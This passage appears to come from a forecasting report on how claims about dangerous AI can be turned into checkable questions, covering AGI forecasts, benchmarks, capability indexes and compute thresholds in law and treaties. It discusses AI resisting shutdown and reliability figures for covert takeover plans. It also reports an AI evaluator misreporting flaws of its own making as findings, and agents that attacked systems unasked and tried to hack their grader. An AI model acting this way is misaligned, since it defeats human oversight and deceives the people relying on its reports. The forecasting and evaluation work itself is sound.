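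An argument that AI will resist shutdown may require only a very short time horizon, since blocking a shutdown might take a few minutes. An argument about automated AI research requires a much longer one, perhaps weeks or months, measured on research tasks rather than software tasks in general. Someone who believes that research divides neatly into 80-hour pieces will set the threshold at 80 hours, while someone who thinks that good research depends on years of accumulated judgement will set it far higher. Measuring AI more precisely would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how research works.

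The success rate an argument requires depends on the consequences of failure for the AI. If it can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, a low rate may be enough. Ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. But real attempts are not independent. On tasks that divide into thirds as GPT-5's did, with even odds on the mixed third, ten attempts would succeed at only about two-thirds of the tasks, because the AI would keep failing at the ones it cannot do. A plan that collapses once people discover it requires much higher reliability. If it has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it works only 36% of the time. Arguments about secret, long-prepared takeovers therefore require horizons at high reliability, which METR cannot measure.

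A forecaster might restate the claim about research as a question about whether, by the end of 2028, an AI will complete at least half of 20 specified research projects that each took an expert about a month, with cheating counted as failure. One timed attempt at each project would cost around $170,000 in total at METR's minimum rate, so money is not the main obstacle. The answer would probably come before any catastrophe. A no would be evidence against predictions of month-long research by that date, but not against the view that the danger starts later. If the AI succeeded, that would establish that AI can do sustained research, but its goals would remain as uncertain as before.

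No horizon on METR's suite could serve the same purpose for the claim that AI could overpower humanity, because none of the tasks involves a continuing exchange with a person, let alone with people trying to stop the AI. A longer horizon would show that an AI can finish more work when nobody interferes.

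## Test scores, AGI questions and combined indexes

A model can have a long time horizon on METR's software tasks and still fail at many tasks that people find easy. One remedy is to require a single system to pass several very different tests. The two best-known forecasting questions of this kind are on Metaculus. They are about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one, and are usually called the weak and strong AGI questions.

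### What the two Metaculus questions require

The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 with four conditions that a single system must meet. The strong question also has four conditions.

| Question | Condition | What it was meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart | Open-ended conversation |
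| Weak | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Common sense |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT maths from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Reasoning without memorised answers |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learning by exploration |
| Strong | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Conversation under expert questioning |
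| Strong | Assemble a large model Ferrari from written instructions | Physical skill |
| Strong | Average 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Breadth of knowledge |
| Strong | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Programming |

A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. The weak question also requires the system to be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem, which means a bundle of four specialised programs would not qualify.

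Small changes in a question's wording can change which systems pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the strong question as it stood in March 2026, when it required a 90% average across the exam subjects. The older wording in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, also required at least 75% in every subject. Under the newer rule, a model could pass with 99% in 52 subjects and zero in the other five.

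In the second half of 2026, neither question had resolved, and the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. Forecasters put half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for the weak question, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for the strong one. The table shows how the medians moved. Its figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones come from saved copies of the questions, including Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

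| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weak question's date came almost 17 years closer within about a year and has since drifted later. The later drift is odd because AI has progressed faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) showed this by comparing forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. Yet the median for weak AGI moved nine months further away between December 2024 and the second half of 2026. The most likely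 explanation is that what keeps the question open has little to do with how capable AI is.

### Complaints about the questions

Critics suspect that many forecasters respond to the label "AGI" rather than the question's detailed conditions. The SAT condition gives this some support, because a current model has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams in training, and companies rarely disclose what they trained on. The weak question might never resolve unless someone builds a model specially for it or the administrators relax the rule. A median of September 2027 makes sense only if forecasters expect one of these to happen or have not read the condition.

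Other forecasts on the same site suggest the same thing. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a "general" AI. Medians do not strictly add up, and because these forecasts have long tails, the true figure is probably later. Even so, the site's users seem to expect superintelligence at roughly the same time as the "general" AI, which has to be able to build a model car. A smaller group of 28 forecasters expects only 39.7% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, against about 60% now. They evidently have in mind something that replaces workers, though none of the conditions requires that.

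*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the weak question's conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who knows where AI is weak will test it there, so the AI has to reach human level in its worst area. Most tests instead reward the average of a system's abilities. AI abilities are very uneven, so a system whose weakest ability matches a person's may be far beyond people at nearly everything else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, while both AGI questions were still open.

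To pass, a model must also pretend to be human. Developers train their models to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests, so a judge can identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon and recognizing the trained refusal. Someone would have to build a model that poses as human and pay for a careful test, so a late date could mean only that nobody had done so.

The remaining conditions may be too easy, because they involve short tasks and a system could do them all without being able to hold down an office job. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its author will feel comfortable calling the system that meets the conditions AGI. In April 2026 traders gave a 76% chance that the answer would be no.

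The two complaints are compatible, since one condition can be too strict and the other three too lenient. Together they make the questions poor restatements of a limit claim. Neither a yes nor a no would settle a premise about flawed goals or taking control, because building a model car and passing exams are harmless, and an AI could be dangerous and still fail to pass for human. If the Turing test is the last condition to be met, the questions may also be answered only after the systems that the argument is about already exist.

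### One system, several verdicts

In autumn 2026, estimates of when AGI would arrive differed by more than twenty years. The *State of AI Report*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050.

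Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that Benaich's report grades its own predictions every year and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them came true. By that rule, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. But the AGI prediction has no conditions to grade, while the panel's definition sets three: AI must outperform the top tenth of experts, in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

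Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about AI systems will not end such disputes, because the definitions measure different things. The paper introduces DAF-AGI, a procedure that scores each definition on five criteria to judge whether it is fit to settle public claims. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. If a company could profit from announcing AGI, for example, its definition deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

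Aguilera Briones tests the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The result depends on what the definition of AGI measures.

| What the definition measures | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a ladder of capability levels | No |
| Profile on tests of human cognitive abilities | No |
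| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of paid labour | Undetermined for lack of evidence |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is unfit for yes-or-no answers | No verdict |

Google DeepMind created the ladder and placed the leading language models on its first rung, "Emerging AGI". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) introduced the cognitive profile, scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and found a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. François Chollet proposed the efficiency measure, which researchers apply using the ARC-AGI puzzles.

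One author chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and Aguilera Briones says others still need to repeat the exercise. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had reached 24% by then, but the winner a year later scored 91%, so at least one of the three refusals now needs a new argument. These limits don't affect the table's main lesson, which is that the judge's choice of definition can change the answer to an "AGI" forecast even when everyone agrees on what the system can do.

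The dispute over the AGI label may not matter much for arguments about catastrophe. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on AI systems' behavior and risks can proceed without the label. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will resist shutdown gains nothing by first settling whether it is AGI.

### How fast thresholds fall

Forecasters could avoid definitions by naming a score on one hard test, but tests that are hard for current models become easier for later ones. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and its makers checked that a web search could not answer them. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need an exact answer. In the paper that introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

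AI systems improved faster on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the model's score from April 2025, when ordinary people averaged 60%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% in its ARC-AGI-2 competition.

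ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, has the AI play small games without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

The 30-point difference comes from the harness, the program that gives a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves. In July OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the solution was to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

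The dispute resumed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The run cost $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

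The right figure depends on its use. Comparing models requires the same harness for all of them. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A test of what AI can do should allow any harness a developer could reasonably supply, since someone with a dangerous aim would use the best one available. The question "an AI scores 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" doesn't specify the harness, so a judge is left to choose between yes and no after the event.

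*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* claims that failing such a test rules out AGI, but that passing does not establish it. The second claim is surely right. The harness results cast doubt on the first, because a model may fail just because a memory setting is missing.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave AI models tasks that they regularly do themselves, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. They graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. The threshold is a score of 100%, which means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

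*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, both averaging 65%. They may have met the easier requirements first, so this score does not mean they are 65% of the way to automation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say that any of these outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it.

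The next round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models met the standard for contractors when analysing a data centre.

These results are a useful corrective to the test scores above, but the finding that "no model passed any task" partly reflects how Epoch maintains its list. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, models will always fail everything on the list. A forecasting question would have to fix the list in advance and count the tasks that AI passes.

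The gap was even larger on freelance work. A reader commenting on the October article cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 paid projects, of which GPT-5 completed 1.7% to an acceptable standard. The same model scored 57% on the cognitive profile. The reader adds that a scoring method that penalises uneven abilities would cut the 57% to about 24%. Here again, the result depends heavily on whether a score reflects a system's average or its weakest points.

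### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Any single test separates models only for a short time before it saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 tests to place roughly 200 models on one scale, which Epoch now publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

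$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as ability rises. Epoch adjusts the formula for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% on average.

Suppose that three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1, and that Test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

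| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 3 |

Model B's 88% on Test 1 puts its ability at 2. It scores 50% on Test 2, so Test 2 must also have a difficulty of 2. Model C scores 73% on Test 2, which puts its ability one unit higher, at 3. Models A and C have no test in common, yet the index places them four units apart and predicts that C would score 95% on Test 1. If the slope of Test 2 were 2 instead of 1, the same 73% would put C only half a unit above B. Epoch therefore estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

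The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch has changed its scale, moving GPT-5's ability from 2.7 to about 150, so a question about "an index of 160" must specify which version of the scale it uses.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, breaks these figures down and puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. A single number cannot show this difference, and the order of the top two depends on how many tests of each kind Epoch includes. By November the successors to those two models were roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

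Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is too simple a measure, and that developers can tune models to particular tests. They still hope the index can give early warning if AI begins to automate AI research, which should make abilities rise faster. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months. Anthropic has also used an index to look for acceleration.

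### Why the units may not be equal

Lewis finds that no measure of AI capability has equal units. This undermines claims about how fast AI is improving. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a point on the index is the same amount of improvement at 120 as at 160.

He separates two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. Both steps can be loose if the scores are used only for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but calling the first person 50% better would be absurd. Similarly, footballers who run faster are better players, other things being equal, but Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional.

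The index's units depend on its S-shaped logistic curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about equally well, with each version explaining between 86% and 87% of the variation. On the straight line, the second improvement is only 1.65 times as large as the first. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the curve's exact shape hardly affects the overall picture.

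Lewis worries more that the tests change along with the models. Test-makers write questions that are hard but not impossible for current systems. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Many new tests of reasoning also appeared that year, and tests from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula is meant to correct for slope, but it assumes that every test follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis concedes that his data would look the same if the acceleration were real and the index had measured it correctly.

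Time horizons have real units, but treating them as units of capability has strange consequences. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 more than doubled the horizon, so on this scale it would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, which turns a steady rise in ability into an exponential rise in hours. On METR's suite, each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

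### Replies to Lewis

Epoch concedes that other things people care about may not rise linearly with its index, but maintains that the index tracks capability, or at least how impressive models are. One of Epoch's own early results is hard to reconcile with that claim. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but most people had found the earlier step more impressive. Epoch suggested that people noticed the later step less because so many models came out in between, or that it had too little data on the older models. The index now starts in 2023.

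Lewis has some sympathy with the view that it might be better to stop talking about "true capability" and use each measure for its own purpose, but he thinks a measure can still be plainly bad. For example, the price of a child's birthday presents is a bad measure of a happy childhood. He also grants that people can roughly compare some gaps without units. For example, the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between Iceland and the United States.

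The history of temperature measurement is more encouraging. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, but physicists eventually found a scale that does not depend on the liquid. AI researchers might find a comparable scale for capability, although they have nothing as dependable as the freezing and boiling points of water to check their instruments against. Until then, Lewis prefers economic indicators, because people understand why a doubling of unemployment matters. But these indicators lag behind the technology, so they are a poor early warning.

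There is also a reply that Lewis does not consider. Let $C(t)$ be ability at time $t$ and let $f$ be any smooth, increasing change of scale. The rate of progress on the new scale is

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(C(t))=f'(C)\,C'(t)$$

If progress suddenly doubles in speed, $C'(t)$ doubles while $f'(C)$ stays the same, because the AI is at the same level just before and just after the break. Every smooth scale therefore shows the same doubling at that moment. A sudden break of the kind Ho and colleagues simulated is evidence of a real change unless the tests changed at the same time, as they did in 2024.

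### Which claims survive a change of scale

Whether progress is gradually accelerating depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose that the best models in three successive years have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Replacing each ability $C$ with $e^C$ gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and progress seems to accelerate sharply. Taking logarithms of the original abilities gives 0, 0.7 and 1.1, and progress seems to slow. Claims such as "AI is improving exponentially", "this was a big jump" and "progress is slowing" depend on the scale in the same way. They can be true of a particular score, but a forecaster has to name that score and shouldn't apply the answer beyond it.

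The order of the models doesn't depend on the scale, because all three scales rank them the same way. The same is true of crossings, the dates when AI first reaches a given level. The second year's model reaches its level in the second year on every scale. The claim "the best model will stop improving altogether" doesn't depend on the scale either, because a score that stays constant on one scale stays constant on the others. Forecasters can often replace a claim about speed with a claim about crossings. Instead of predicting that "progress will double", they can ask whether a model will beat Fable 5.2 on a fixed set of tests before June 2027.

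This protection covers only changes to the final scale. Rescaling the separate tests before combining them can still reverse an ordering. If one model scores 99% and 50% on two tests and another scores 90% and 75%, the second has the higher average, 82.5% against 74.5%. But if the scorer first converts each result to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the first has the higher average, 2.3 against 1.6. Converting to log-odds gives more weight to eliminating the last few errors, which matter a great deal for an autopilot and much less for a scientist looking for ideas.

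A forecast that a trend will cross some level also needs a reason why that level matters, which the trend line can't provide. An index of 170 means little by itself. Meeting Epoch's standard for its employees means that the work is good enough to use, whatever the scale. A limit claim needs a threshold like Epoch's, chosen because the argument depends on it.

Ranking models by capability can help test a claim even when nobody knows the threshold. To test for resistance to shutdown, an evaluator could rank 20 models by the index and check whether the higher-ranked ones block a shutdown more often. The index doesn't need equal units, because the test uses only the models' order. A clear rise would support the claim that capability brings resistance, though differences in how developers trained the newer models could also explain it. No rise, or a fall, would count against the claim over the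 range tested.

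## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a fixed unit that capability indexes lack. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about $3\times10^{25}$ operations.

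The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown steadily, by about fourfold a year over the past decade according to Genewein and colleagues. A forecaster could therefore restate a claim about "sufficiently advanced" AI as a claim about models trained with, say, $10^{28}$ operations, and use the trend to estimate roughly when such models will appear. But it is hard to justify choosing that threshold over one a thousand times larger.

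### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast AI capability from training compute. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra's calculation starts with an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who had judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, though anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ seemed plausible. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times his central figure, or $10^{16}$ operations a second, to run.

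She then estimated the compute needed to train it, using several comparisons with biology, or anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the total is $10^{24}$. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animal nervous systems over all of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra gave most weight, 65%, to three anchors between these extremes, which extrapolate from how much data neural networks need as they grow. These estimates depend heavily on how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. Feedback after a month instead of a second multiplies the training compute by 2.6 million.

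Cotra's last step was to estimate affordability. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

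Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. This is a strong objection to the anchors, which span 17 orders of magnitude and still have no test. It doesn't apply to the affordability forecasts, which anyone could check within a few years.

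Those forecasts have proved the least accurate part of the report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's date to algorithms, which improved much faster than she had assumed. Multiplied together, her figures for the years after 2025 give growth of about 2.5-fold a year in effective training compute. At that rate, a developer eight orders of magnitude short of the target would need 20 years to reach it, compared with eight years at tenfold annual growth.

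### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute is the amount of training compute that older algorithms would have needed to match a model's performance. If a new method halves the operations required to reach a given level of performance, $10^{25}$ operations with it count as $2\times10^{25}$.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms need about a third of the compute for the same result:

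$$1.5\times2.5\times3=11.25$$

They round this down to ten. The factor for algorithms is the least certain of the three. It comes from image recognition, where researchers have tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012. Ho and colleagues, who built the index that Epoch publishes, estimate a sixfold yearly gain for modern models, which would raise the product to 22.5. Compounded over ten years, the higher rate gives a total more than 3,000 times larger.

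Part of the growth would continue even if investment stopped rising. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This matters for any argument that assumes only a few large companies can build dangerous systems, because the price of a given ability keeps falling after those companies have built it.

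These figures don't measure how capable the resulting models will be. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between. To turn an input such as "a thousand times the effective compute" into a forecast of what AI can do, forecasters also need to know how capabilities change with compute, which researchers have measured only over a limited range.

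Researchers apply the same idea to single techniques. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and 70% with a calculator. If five times the training compute would also have raised the score to 70%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 for techniques that developers add after training, and a count of training operations leaves out nearly all of the gains from these techniques. Most of the techniques they surveyed gave gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

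The gain depends on the test, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation. It also depends on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. A laboratory that tried it only in small experiments might discard it. A model's "effective compute" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the performance to match and the size of run at which to compare methods. Nobody can check the comparison directly for the largest models. If algorithms have improved a hundredfold, checking a run of $10^{26}$ operations would require a run of $10^{28}$ with obsolete methods, which nobody will pay for.

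### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Lawmakers have based thresholds on raw compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier" model at $10^{26}$ operations, a figure used earlier in a US executive order of October 2023.

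Draft treaties set lower compute thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Rule or proposal | Operations | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk |
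| California and New York | $10^{26}$ | Model counts as "frontier" |
| MIRI draft, new training | $10^{24}$ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | $10^{23}$ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | $10^{22}$ | Inspectors must approve the run |

These rules differ in which compute they count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) or also later training and the compute a model uses when it runs. California's definition includes later training.

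In MIRI's draft, a compute figure replaces a limit claim without testing it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely check. It then treats anyone who trains above the limits without permission as trying to build one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set the cap conservatively. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the cap allows. Their precedent is the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But kilotons, unlike training compute, directly measure destructive force, and a 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive in any later year.

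### How fast a threshold decays

If algorithms become $g$ times more efficient each year, a result that once needed $C_0$ operations needs $C_0/g^t$ after $t$ years. The table uses $C_0 = 10^{26}$ and the two estimates of algorithmic progress above for $g$.

| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3\times10^{25}$ | $1.7\times10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | $2.8\times10^{24}$ |
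| 3 | $3.7\times10^{24}$ | $4.6\times10^{23}$ |

At the faster rate, a fixed threshold becomes ten times too high in about 15 months. A model that would have needed $10^{26}$ operations when the executive order appeared would need less than half of MIRI's cap by late 2026 at the faster rate, and nearly four times the cap at the slower rate. The right-hand column may exaggerate the decay, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a very large run may save less in the smaller run that is supposed to replace it. However, a small developer can also reduce the compute it needs by training on a larger model's answers, which would make the decay faster.

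Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Their draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same chips could match the result of that training run in 51 days after two years. A hardware limit that works when the agreement is signed can therefore fail later even if everyone complies with it.

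Hidden chips also make compute caps harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals with caps from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. It concludes that as the compute needed for a violation falls, inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden facilities, though they could still control declared sites and track new chips from the few factories that make them. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth of that size could perform $10^{24}$ operations in a month.

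### Anthropic's figure for 2026

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than $10^{26}$ operations, and that many had used considerably less. Outsiders had generally estimated that the models used more.

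Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, warned the same day that a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs alone could therefore miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). He added that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how, in that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked and tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic had supported $10^{26}$ in California as a starting point, but since June it has recommended $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the lower figure to catch more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

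backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes later training and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for the largest models to use more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used $3\times10^{26}$. If methods found since then save a factor of three, repeating it would still take $10^{26}$. On that guess, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would cover the strongest model of the year but only barely cover the first model to reproduce it.

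The disclosure also weakens the case for forecasting from compute trends. Trend lines fitted to public estimates of training compute for Claude models were fitted partly to errors, all of them overestimates. Overestimating compute makes algorithms look less efficient than they are, so corrected figures should imply faster algorithmic progress.

### How the 2026 pacing proposals define the level

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Like a restated limit claim, such a proposal needs a level that an outsider can recognise. Few of the proposals include a training-compute figure.

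In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would set common limits based on how well a model predicts text, and lift each one only after agreed progress in monitoring AI.

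| Proposal | What it limits | What a judge must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Using a new model for AI research, for 60–90 days | Whether its capabilities are "significantly greater" |
| Lifland and colleagues, age rule | Using a model for AI research until about nine months after training | When training ended |
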